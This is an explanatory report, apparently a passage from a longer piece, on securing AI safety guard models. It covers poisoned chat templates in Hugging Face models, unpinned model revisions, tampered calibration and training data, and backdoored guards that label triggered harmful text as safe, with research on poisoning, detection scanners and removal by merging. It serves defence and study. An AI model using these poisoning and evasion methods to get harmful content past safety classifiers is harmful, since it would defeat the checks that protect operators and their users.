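KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* ("Trojans in GGUF models on Hugging Face", 2026) points out that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected, although the title of Düzgün's report counts these downloads as victims. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, which by then had 2,807 downloads in total, according to Faisal. On November 29, KIberblick found a file on another model site, Ollama, with the same hash as one of the malicious files. The Ollama file was still available and had 173 downloads.

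Five models in 3.27 million is a very low rate, but it is a minimum, because reading templates and checking for extra data at the end of a file would not reveal weights that someone had retrained to make a model behave badly.

The attackers advertised all five as versions of chat models without the usual restrictions, and none was a guard. But an attacker could also change the template in a guard's repository after release. Most guards use safetensors, whose loader rejects a file with extra data at the end, so an attacker could not hide a program there. The template is a separate file in those repositories, so an attacker could replace it without changing the weights file or its hash.

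### Pinning to a commit hash

An operator pins a model by giving the loading library a commit hash in its `revision` setting. The hash covers every file in that revision, including the template, so later changes to the repository don't affect the operator until someone changes the setting.

The full 40-character commit hash matters because the seven-character form on the hub's pages has only about 268 million possible values, few enough for an attacker to produce another revision that shares it.

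The `revision` setting also accepts a branch or a tag, but either can later point to a different revision. The "main" branch points to the newest revision by design, and an attacker can move a tag, as happened with Trivy. Bandit, a tool that checks Python code for security problems, warns about branches and tags for this reason (rule *B615*).

According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446*, the timing flaw in diffusers did not affect users who had pinned a commit hash, because the check and the load both received the same files.

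### How many projects pin their models

Few projects pin their models, although estimates vary with what each study counts. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined 401 fairly popular open-source applications as of February 2024 and found that only 47 specified a version for any model. *Silent Injection* (Hinds and Kammel) checked 1,668 GitHub repositories that use Hugging Face's libraries and applied a stricter standard, counting tags and branches as unpinned. It rated two repositories safe and 48 partially safe.

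*LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) examined 692 projects that use language models, including models that run on a provider's servers. The study's tool found at least one call without a fixed model version in 381 of them.

| Study | Projects | What counts as pinned | Share that pin |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Software Dependencies 2.0* | 401 | A commit hash or a tag | 12% |
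| Hinds and Kammel | 1,668 | Commit hashes throughout | 0.1% |
| Chenail-Larcher and colleagues | 692 | No call to an unfixed version found | 45% |

The 45% figure is probably too high. The tool examines one file at a time and missed more than a quarter of the problems that people found by hand, although it also raised some false alarms. None of the studies reports a separate figure for guards, and companies that run guards may be more careful than the average open-source project.

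### What pinning misses

Pinning keeps a model's files the same, whether or not they are harmful. An operator who pinned a Mir2k model on November 25 would have kept the clean template, but also the hidden program. Pinning it two days later would have preserved the complete attack. KIberblick recommends recording the commit and the file's hash, and warns that a matching hash shows that a file has not changed, not that it is harmless. The operator therefore needs to examine a revision before pinning it.

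Pinning an adapter may not pin its base model. The adapter's configuration often specifies the base model without a revision, so the library loads the newest version. If the publisher retrains the base model, the pinned adapter applies its adjustments to weights it was not made for. The operator can pin the base model separately, or merge the adapter into it and store the result.

A model's configuration may take its custom Python code from a second repository, which needs its own pin. The code may also download other files, and if those downloads are unpinned, the files can change even when the operator has pinned the repository. When Siddiq and colleagues ran Bandit on the custom code in Hugging Face repositories, unpinned downloads were the most common medium-severity finding, with 3,803 instances.

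Sometimes the loading software does not apply the pin. Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code, weights* reproduces an advisory about the inference library vLLM. For one audio model, vLLM applied the operator's pin to the main weights but not to a second set loaded from the same repository. Two other cases could affect text guards. vLLM did not apply the pin when an operator loaded a single GGUF file directly from a repository, and it did not always apply a separate pin for custom code.

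OSV's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026) rates the vLLM flaw 6.5 out of 10 for severity. Version 0.22.0 fixed it, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026) records no exploitation. But until operators upgraded, they could not rely on a pin to identify which files were running, and this would have made any change in verdicts harder to investigate.

Storing every file locally and running the guard without access to the hub closes most of these gaps. If the operator forgot to store the base model or a piece of code, the guard fails to load instead of fetching the newest version. The same isolated process also protects credentials.

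An operator can't do this with a hosted guard. The service's name for a model is often an alias, which the provider can redirect to a newer version. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues point out that the same application code can then produce different results with no change in the project's history, which makes testing and safety reviews harder. They recommend accepting only fixed model versions and having automated checks reject aliases. Where a provider offers no fixed version, the operator can send the service the same labelled examples every day and compare the verdicts. This will reveal large shifts, but only after the new version has started classifying real traffic.

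### The cost of delayed updates

The main objection to pinning guards is that guards need frequent updates. People keep finding new ways to disguise harmful requests, and a guard that never changes will miss more of these requests over time. Automatic updates deliver improvements as soon as the publisher releases them.

Pinning does not rule out updates, because an operator can move the pin after testing a new revision. A staged update might go as follows:

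1. Download the new revision to a test machine and compare its files with the old ones, including the chat template, the configuration and any code.
2. Run both versions on the same labelled examples, and adjust the threshold if the scores have shifted.
3. Run the new version alongside the old one on real traffic, recording its verdicts without acting on them.
4. Let the new version make decisions on a small share of traffic, then on all of it, and keep the old revision in case of problems.

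The file comparison is essential because it would show the lines added to a poisoned template even if none of the labelled examples contained the trigger. Some inference programs also accept a separate template file, so operators can use one they have already reviewed instead of the downloaded one. ThreatRoundup recommends this for GGUF models.

Whether delaying updates for testing reduces missed messages overall depends on how long the tests take and how often updates go wrong. In the invented example, suppose the retailer receives 10,000 harmful messages a month, and a good update would reduce the share it misses from 20% to 15%. Delaying that update by two weeks causes about 250 additional misses. A bad update that raises the share to 35% and goes unnoticed for two months causes 3,000. If testing catches every bad update, a two-week delay prevents more misses than it causes when more than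 about one update in 13 is that bad. With a two-day delay, the additional misses fall to about 33 and the threshold to about one update in 90.

By these figures, short, largely automated tests are better than long reviews. The figures also leave out the rare malicious update that takes over the host, which could do far more harm than a few thousand missed messages.

Some threats need a response in less than two days. If a new way of evading the guard is spreading, the retailer can temporarily lower the threshold and accept more false positives. With a guard such as gpt-oss-safeguard, it can edit the policy text instead. The retailer should test these changes too, but they don't require new files from outside.

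Neglect may be a bigger problem than the time spent on testing. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) followed 323 open-source projects and found that developers changed which models they used in only 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next. They changed software libraries about three times as often. Projects also tended to add models without removing old ones.

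The study counted changes in the projects' choice of models, so it would not show how often an unpinned model changed under the same name. A pinned guard, though, changes only when a developer decides to change it, which seems to happen rarely. An operator who pins a guard therefore also needs someone to check regularly for new revisions. Otherwise the guard may stay the same for years while attackers find better ways to evade it.

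## Training and calibration data

Pinning keeps a guard's files unchanged, but it doesn't show whether somebody corrupted the data that shaped them. Four sets of data matter here.

| Data | Purpose | What corruption would change | Check that could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Teach the guard to tell safe text from unsafe text | The guard's judgement, either generally or on one subject | Running the guard on labelled items that the training team cannot edit |
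| Threshold examples | Set the guard's threshold | How much the guard blocks, with no change to its weights | Counting how many fresh harmless items and known harmful items it flags |
| Compression examples | Show which weights matter most when a publisher shrinks the model | How much accuracy the smaller model loses, and on which items | Comparing the verdicts of the full and compressed models |
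| Test examples | Measure error rates before release | The reported error rates, while the guard stays the same | Repeating the test on items that someone else holds |

Guards and the benchmarks used to test them can share public data sources. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, trained a guard on 40,000 examples from two public collections, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, took about half of the 32,460 items in their benchmark from the same two collections. An attacker who altered one of these collections could affect both a guard and a benchmark meant to expose its mistakes. Mo and colleagues reduced that risk by relabelling every item.

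Publishers compress a guard by storing its weights less precisely or removing some of them. Some methods first run sample texts through the model to find the weights that matter most. If the samples contained no harmful text, compression could damage the weights that detect it. Compression can change verdicts even without tampering. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites a study in which a safety classifier flagged fewer items at the same threshold after compression. Operators therefore need to set the threshold using the compressed version they will run.

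### How a threshold is set

An operator can set a guard's threshold using only harmless examples. The guard scores each example, and the operator sets the threshold at the quantile of the scores that matches the target false-positive rate. For a 1% target, this is the score that only the top 1% of harmless examples reach.

*ConformalGuard* (2026) screens for phishing by comparing each new item with known legitimate examples. It clears the item automatically if more than about 10% of those examples look at least as suspicious. The guaranteed limit on false positives holds only if the examples resemble the traffic the classifier will receive.

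With 1,000 harmless examples and a target false-positive rate of 1%, about ten of the highest-scoring examples determine the threshold. The scores of the other 990 don't affect it as long as they stay below it.

Suppose the retailer's annotators mistakenly mark eight harmful messages as harmless, and the guard scores five of them above every harmless message in the file. The tenth-highest score in the file, which sets the threshold, is now the fifth-highest harmless score. The threshold rises, and the guard flags about 0.5% of harmless messages instead of 1%, but it also misses any harmful message that scores between the old threshold and the new one. Ten mislabeled messages with scores that high would put the threshold above every harmless score in the file.

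Annotators can also make the opposite mistake and mark harmless messages as harmful because they sound dangerous. This leaves easier examples in the harmless file, which lowers the threshold, so the guard later flags more than 1% of real harmless traffic.

Shire and Kim measured a worst case on linear probes, which are small classifiers that read the main model's internal activity instead of its text. In nine tests, they set the threshold using 1,000 harmless prompts. With clean data, the probes caught between 35% and 72% of harmful prompts. When the calibration data included ten of the highest-scoring harmful prompts, the probes caught between 0.6% and 1.7%. In four of the nine tests, five such prompts cut detection by at least ten percentage points.

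Ordinary labelling errors would usually do less damage than deliberate tampering, because few of them fall on the highest-scoring items. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that a review of 1,420 apparent mistakes by its guard on public benchmarks found 731 to be labelling errors in the benchmarks. Most of these were harmless items that annotators had marked as harmful. Only 3% of the items that the guard had flagged and the benchmarks had labelled safe were mislabelled. At that rate, the ten examples that set a threshold would contain less than one error on average.

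That figure comes from one guard, and the reviewers judged the labels against the guard's own written policy. Less careful labelling could produce many more errors. Mo and colleagues had three AI models label their benchmark, and the models disagreed on about 38% of the items, either about whether an item was safe or about which category it violated. People settled those cases.

### Protecting the calibration file

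A file of 1,000 short messages can change a guard's verdicts as much as an edit to its weights, so it needs the same hashing, access control and review. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies, recommends hashes for datasets and a digital signature from whoever makes each revision. These measures reveal later changes, but they don't correct labels that were wrong from the start. To look for those, someone can read the 20 or 30 highest-scoring examples labelled "harmless", which takes a few minutes and covers the most important ones.

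A larger file also reduces the effect of a fixed number of errors. With 5,000 examples and the same 1% target, about 50 examples determine the threshold. Ten high-scoring errors would lower the false positive rate only from 1% to about 0.8%.

In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) propose dividing the calibration data into separate parts, setting a threshold on each and taking a majority vote, so that one bad example affects only one part. They tested the method on image classification. On a small file with a 1% target, it could make tampering easier. If the retailer split 1,000 examples into five parts, only two examples would determine each threshold. An attacker could then control the vote with six high-scoring harmful items, two in each of three parts, whereas controlling the single threshold of the undivided file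 would take ten.

Setting the threshold from live traffic needs no labelled file, but it lets anyone who sends messages influence the threshold. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps the threshold at the same rank among live scores when the main model changes. When the share of harmful prompts in the traffic rose from 1% to 5%, detection fell to 32% or less in all nine tests. *WAPP* (2026) describes the same weakness in web firewalls that learn their rules from live traffic, and tests a defence that filters out untrusted traffic before the firewall learns from it.

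The evidence on corrupted calibration data comes from experiments. Shire and Kim assume that an attacker can write to the calibration file and do not show that anyone has had such access. Neither Scholten and Günnemann nor the NSA guidance describes a real attack on a guard's calibration data. Such an attack could still have happened unnoticed, since a threshold set slightly too high causes few complaints.

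### How reliable the scores are

A guard's scores are well calibrated if they match how often it is right. For example, of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. Researchers usually measure this by grouping verdicts by confidence, finding the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards on 12 public benchmarks and found them generally overconfident. The lowest average gap between confidence and accuracy was 14.4 percentage points for prompts and 11.4 for responses. Liu and colleagues regard anything above ten as poor. A guard could classify accurately and still give unreliable confidence scores. On prompts designed to defeat safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8 out of 100 but a gap of 34.9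 points.

Newer guards still have this problem. On a different set of benchmarks, Lek and colleagues measured an average gap of 13.8 points for Qwen3Guard and 8.8 points for their own guard. Their guard compares how well "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the whole text, instead of predicting a single verdict word.

Poor calibration matters most when an operator accepts a default threshold such as 0.5, because that choice assumes the scores are accurate. A threshold set from a quantile depends only on how the guard ranks items, so it can work even if every score is too high, but it stops working well when the scores bunch together. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons before answering were at zero or one, which left almost no room to place a threshold. With false positives limited to 1%, that guard kept only about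 a tenth of its ability to catch harmful items.

A common correction, temperature scaling, adjusts all of a guard's scores with one number fitted to labelled examples. Liu and colleagues found that it reduced the gap from 4.3 points to 1.5 for a guard that gives only a label. They also found that contextual calibration worked well for prompts. This method needs no labelled examples, so an attacker has no calibration file to alter.

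Even a carefully chosen threshold may not suit a new use. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a policy under which a guard decides only when it is confident and refers all other cases to a person or a stronger model. Without calibration training, the guard's confidence varied between kinds of task, and it would have referred most cases. A sudden rise in referrals may therefore have a cause other than tampering.

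### Retraining on reported attacks

The most useful examples of a new attack on guards come from the attackers. A guard retrained on reported attacks is therefore trained on text that attackers wrote, and some of them may have written it to influence the retraining.

The security company Sangfor has updated its guard this way since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor's staff collect at least 30 examples of a new threat from sources such as customer traffic, internal tests and security forums. AI models then generate about 4,000 training examples from these, and the system retrains the guard. The process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. In two months, it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

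This speed is valuable, but it gives a few reports a lot of influence. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested guards including Llama Guard 4 and found that corrupting about 1% of the training data caused large errors in both directions, with the guards flagging harmless items and passing harmful ones.

Sangfor's staff spend about two hours on each threat, confirming that it is real and preparing the evidence before retraining starts. Ming and colleagues write that they deliberately kept this step because it makes the process "hard to poison". That is plausible, but their main experiments measure accuracy and speed, not resistance to an attacker.

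An operator could add protection by capping the share of examples that come from any one customer, or by waiting until several unconnected customers report the same attack. Sangfor's system also looks for unfamiliar traffic and alerts staff when it finds a group of at least 30 similar conversations. One person could easily send 30 messages, so counting separate customers would be safer than counting conversations. Counting accounts is weaker than counting customers because an attacker can open many accounts, as the fake likes for Privacy Filter showed.

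The generated examples need review as well. In Sangfor's system, an AI model checks each example's label, and faulty examples are sent back for replacement. The system also checks the batch as a whole. For example, the examples of a new way of disguising requests must cover all ten of the company's harm categories. But the same evidence guides both the generation and the checks, so misleading evidence could affect both. A person reading a random sample would provide a more independent check.

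Restoring the previous model may not be enough to undo a bad update. Sangfor trains each version from the original base model on all the data it has kept so far. If staff find that an old batch was corrupt, they have to remove it from the collection, or it will affect every later version. A record of each batch's source and hash makes removal much easier.

### Keeping the test set apart

Sangfor releases a new version of its guard only if the F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and falls by no more than five points on any earlier one. It compares each version with the previous one, so small losses could add up over several releases unless someone also compares the guard with much older versions. The staff set aside the 30 or more starting examples before building each test set, so the guard is not tested on examples used in its training.

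A guard model's test set needs a different owner, different storage and different credentials from its training data. If the two were in separate files but one stolen password opened both, an attacker could corrupt the guard through its training data and edit the test set so that the guard still scored well. The training team can submit a finished guard and receive its error rates without seeing the test items.

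*ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, follows part of this approach. Its protocol holds back the test data until the model and decision rules are final, and its repository records hashes of the model and settings. The paper acknowledges that its saved files cannot independently prove the order of every step. A separate custodian could provide better evidence by recording when the finished model arrived and when the test began.

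Test items can also leak into training by accident. Before one experiment, Shire and Kim removed 7,598 training conversations whose opening prompts matched items they had reserved for testing. Their check read only one field, so it missed 763 reserved items elsewhere in the remaining conversations, which they found later. A guard can score too well on items it was trained on, so the search for overlaps has to cover the full text.

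The test set also needs enough harmful examples in each category. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who altered an update to the main model so that their probe would miss one category of harm. The attack succeeded in three of five attempts on one of the three categories they tried. Two checks of overall performance detected none of these successes, but a small reserved set of harmful prompts, with 47 to 99 per category, detected all three. The researchers designed this check after seeing the attack, and their simulated attacker did not try to evade it. They warn that it protects only the categories it covers, and only while the prompts stay secret. Sangfor's nine published test sets are useful for comparing guards, but attackers can read them, so an operator also needs unpublished test items.

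## Guard models with hidden backdoors

A backdoored guard gives the same verdicts as a clean guard on ordinary inputs, but gives a wrong verdict chosen by the attacker when the input contains the trigger. The trigger can be any feature the guard has learned to recognise, and may look unremarkable to a person. The backdoor most useful to an attacker makes the guard label a harmful message "safe" whenever the trigger is present.

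*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) measures a backdoor by two rates: how often it activates with the trigger and how often it activates without it. An attacker wants the first rate close to 100% and the second close to zero. The second rate is needed because a broken guard that answers "safe" to everything also passes every message with the trigger, though a few test items would expose it.

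### Why a benchmark can miss a backdoor

Suppose an operator tests a clean guard and a backdoored one on 10,000 labelled messages, none of which contains the trigger. The two guards give the same verdicts, so they get the same score, say 95%. Testing them on 100,000 messages of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of their accuracy, but no information about the backdoor. Keeping the test messages secret doesn't help either, because secret messages are no more likely to contain the trigger.

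A test set could contain the trigger by luck. If a share *p* of ordinary messages contains it, the chance that it appears at least once in *N* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a trigger that occurs in one message in a billion, that is about 1 in 100,000 with 10,000 test messages and 1 in 1,000 with a million. Even if the trigger did appear, the operator would probably overlook it, because it would add one mistake to the 500 that the guard makes anyway.

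A benchmark score estimates how often a guard model is wrong about messages like those in the benchmark. An attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every message they send, so a backdoor that almost never affects ordinary customers can work nearly every time for the attacker.

### The BadJudge experiments

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models that judge text. Most of their experiments used judges that rate chatbot answers, but one used a Llama guard with about a billion parameters. They corrupted 10% of the guard's training data so that it would label toxic prompts as safe when a trigger was present.

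The poisoning raised the attack's success rate by about 38 percentage points, from 45% to 83%. The 83% comes from the paper's detailed results, but its abstract gives 89%. The guard's accuracy on ordinary prompts went from 92.72% to 92.74%, so an operator who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

In the experiments on answer-rating judges, the attack's success depended strongly on the attacker's access to the training data. The judges in the table rated answers from one to five, and the attacker wanted a five. Each figure comes from 80 test questions, with 10% of the training data poisoned using the trigger that the judges learned most easily.

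| What the attacker controls | Example | Answers given the top mark after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| The text of some examples | Someone who plants web pages that a developer may collect | 1.25% |
| The text and its labels | A dishonest annotator | 25% |
| The text, the labels and the choice of examples to poison | Someone who publishes tampered weights | 93.8% |

Before the poisoning, the judges gave none of these answers the top mark. Someone who publishes a backdoored guard has the highest level of access, because they choose all the training data. With that access, poisoning 1% of the data made the judge give the top mark more than three-quarters of the time. An attacker who can only submit messages to a guard that retrains on reported attacks has much less control, especially if staff check the labels.

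### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Tong and colleagues describe the attack by the percentage of data poisoned, which suggests that a developer could dilute the poisoned data by adding more clean data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger.

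The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents, but 100 were too few. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

The team also tested fine-tuning, which is closer to how developers make guards. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack worked about equally well whether the training set contained 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave similar results.

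A developer therefore can't rely on a large training set to cancel the effect of a few bad examples. In a guard's training set of 40,000 examples, like the one Lek and colleagues used, 250 bad examples would be 0.6% of the total. But Souly and colleagues did not test guards, and the number needed could be higher or lower for a model that learns to classify text.

Their experiments also covered only simple behaviours and did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Fine-tuning a base model into a guard might weaken a backdoor in the same way. If the gibberish backdoor survived, the guard would return an unreadable verdict, and a system that fails open would let the message through.

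### Backdoored models on public hubs

Researchers have published backdoored models that are openly labeled as such. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested a scanner developed at Microsoft on 47 backdoored models, two of which came from Hugging Face and had "backdoor" in their names. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for methods of recovering triggers, includes about 800 backdoored models, some of which wrongly classify text as safe or unsafe.

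These models are useful for research, and anyone who reads the label knows what they contain. But someone could copy the weights into a new repository with an ordinary name. A signature on the copy would show who approved the weights but wouldn't show whether they contain a backdoor.

None of these studies reports a backdoored guard in production. Tong and colleagues made theirs for an experiment, and the malicious models that Düzgün found hid their instructions in chat templates. This is only weak evidence that such guards do not exist, since few people would report text that a guard missed. Still, credential theft is probably the more common threat, because many criminals can make money from stolen passwords, while a backdoored guard is valuable mainly to someone who wants to get particular text past the companies that use it.

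### Whether a backdoor can stay secret

People other than the attacker can sometimes exploit a backdoor. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, studied image classifiers with backdoors activated by small patches in a picture. Using only the finished classifier and some test images, they made new patches that worked as well as the original trigger, or better. The same method failed on clean classifiers, so the poisoning had created the weakness.

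Their method needed a person to pick out suspicious areas of an image, and it does not transfer directly to text. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found a similar looseness in language models, where parts of a trigger often activated the backdoor. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. This gives other attackers more ways to exploit a backdoor and defenders more chances to find it.

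#### The undetectability theorem

A more sophisticated attacker may be able to keep control. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can slightly alter any application, for example by changing the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it.

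In their definition, a dishonest training procedure produces a classifier *h* and a key. A second procedure uses the key to turn any input *x* into a very similar input *x′* for which *h*(*x′*) is the opposite of *h*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish *h* from an honestly trained classifier. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which excludes methods such as trying every possible key.

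Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results, which differ in what the inspector can see.

The first applies to any classifier but assumes an inspector who can only send inputs and read the verdicts. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, and the classifier reverses its verdict when an input has a valid one. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature, so the inspector cannot find even one input on which the clean and backdoored classifiers differ. Seeing earlier attacks doesn't help anyone create new ones, unlike with the image classifiers that Sun and colleagues studied. Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but impractical to reverse.

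The second result assumes an inspector who can read all the weights and training data. It covers only certain simple networks with a single hidden layer of randomly generated weights. The attacker runs the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof for one type of network assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) cannot be solved efficiently. The proof for the other type assumes that a particular kind of faint pattern hidden in random data is hard to detect.

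Language-model guards are much larger, and developers train all their layers, so the second result does not apply to them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive normal training. The first result does apply, so someone who uses a hosted guard cannot rule out every backdoor by sending it test messages, however many they send. An operator who downloads the weights may have a better chance of detecting a backdoor, because the signature construction is not designed to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. But the check could still be very hard to find among billions of numbers.

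#### Replies to the theorem

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by two of the four researchers who proved the theorem and others, proves that an operator can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without finding it, using only the model's answers. The techniques rely on the fact that, for some problems, an operator can work out the answer for one input from the answers for random inputs. For example, if the correct answers follow a linear rule, the operator can add a random number *r* to the input *x*, ask the model about *x* + *r* and about *r*, and subtract the second answer from the first. The model never receives the attacker's exact input, so the trigger is unlikely to work.

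Whether this is possible depends on the structure of the correct answers, not on the model. Judgements about whether a message is harmful do not follow a simple mathematical rule, so these proofs probably give guard operators little direct help.

Kaneko's reply concerns backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of poisoned training data. If the attacker's training teaches a guard to recognise triggers that were not in that data, it has produced a working trigger detector from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get an equally accurate detector. If the trigger rule is too hard to learn from examples, neither the attacker nor the defender can train a detector this way.

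Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. With a learnable rule and 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. With a rule designed to be very hard to learn, both sets of models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples without learning the rule.

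This result limits what a dishonest annotator can hide, but the defender needs representative examples of the trigger. An operator is unlikely to have these before an attack, so the result is most useful afterwards, when the operator's logs may contain enough triggered messages to train a detector. The proof also does not cover someone who edits the weights directly, as a malicious publisher of a downloaded guard can. Kaneko cites a 2024 method for building cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in most language models.

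### Finding a backdoor

The Microsoft scanner needs a model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples:

1. It gives the model only the opening markers of its chat template and collects the text that the model produces under 510 different settings.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this text, since the trigger may be among them.
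3. It ranks these strings by their effect on the model. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable and change what the model would normally have written.
4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them produces a large change in behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that made them produce a fixed sentence, and five of six with backdoors that made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner with a 20% false alarm rate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising none.

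Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on some of the same models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's intended output, detected 43% to 92% of the backdoored models in three model families and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. ICLScan, which needs to know what the backdoor does, detected 0% to 67% across the four families. The Microsoft scanner detected 67% to 100%.

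#### Applying the scanner to guards

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and recommends using it as one of several defences. A false "safe" is a fixed response, but "safe" is also a guard's normal verdict on most messages. The scanner's 27 test prompts are simple questions that a guard would classify as safe with or without the trigger, so a backdoor might cause no visible change. An operator would at least need to replace these prompts with harmful ones that the guard normally flags. The predictability signal may also be weak, since many guards already give their verdicts with very high confidence.

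The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on meaning instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the scanner's main premise on such a backdoor. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This was not a full test of the scanner, because it used one setting and Microsoft used 510. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover meaning-based triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic cases.

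Older methods search for an input that produces a particular output. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that these may work on classifiers with few possible answers. Most guards have only two or three, and an operator can guess that the attacker wants "safe". Kaneko used one such method, Piccolo, to find likely triggers in backdoored language models when the target response was known. The results were enough to reconstruct triggers with up to eight parts, but most attempts failed at ten. Those models were backdoored to produce a fixed sentence, so the method still needs testing on guards.

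A search of this kind can also find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training without any backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which appears to describe the same benchmark as *ToxScreen*, reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor, and that the searches were more likely to find jailbreaks. A search for text that makes a guard answer "safe" would have the same problem, because attackers can evade clean guards too. An operator who finds such text can try it on other guards built on the same base model or on an earlier release. A much larger effect on one guard would be a reason for suspicion.

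#### Detecting the trigger as it arrives

Other methods examine each input while the model is running. Tong and colleagues tested three such methods on their answer-rating judges, using three kinds of trigger.

| Method | Inputs with the trigger that it flagged | Inputs without the trigger that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ONION, which looks for words that make the text less natural | 79–94% | 81–83% |
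| BKI, which looks for words that sharply change the model's internal activity | 0–53% | 20% |
| Checking whether the judge's explanation matches its score | 26–66% | 78% |

None of these defenses would be practical for a guard. ONION flagged nearly everything, and checking explanations flagged clean inputs more often than triggered ones. BKI completely missed two of the three kinds of trigger, and at its false alarm rate it would flag one in five harmless messages.

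Probes that read a model's internal activity have done much better under controlled conditions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which simple probes scored a triggered input higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. According to the paper, the signal may not appear in other types of model, or when an attacker has trained the backdoor to avoid a known probe. An operator would also have to keep the probe somewhere the guard's publisher could not alter it.

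### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An operator can also change the guard's weights to try to disrupt any backdoor they contain. The simplest way is to merge the guard with another model made from the same base by averaging their weights. This weakens behaviour that only one of the models has learned.

Tong and colleagues tested merging and two other defences on their judges, but not on the guard. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded when the attacker had the highest level of access.

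| Defence | Judges that mark one answer | Judges that choose between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| Adding worked examples to the prompt | 75.0% | 93.8% |
| More training on clean data | 6.3% | Not reported |
| Merging two models | 0% | 58.8% |

For judges that mark one answer, merging two poisoned models reduced the attack's measured success rate to zero, although with only 80 test questions the true rate could be as high as about 4%. Merging also raised these judges' agreement with a separate AI judge from 45% to 54%, whereas further training on clean data lowered it to 35%. For judges that choose between two answers, the attack still succeeded after merging far more often than the 22.5% measured before the poisoning. The "near zero" success rate described in the paper's abstract therefore applies only to judges that mark one answer.

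Merging a guard requires a second guard with the same structure, preferably one that another publisher made from the same base model. The merged guard is in effect a new model, so the operator has to test it and set a new threshold. If the backdoor came from the shared base model, both guards may contain it, and averaging their weights would do little to remove it.

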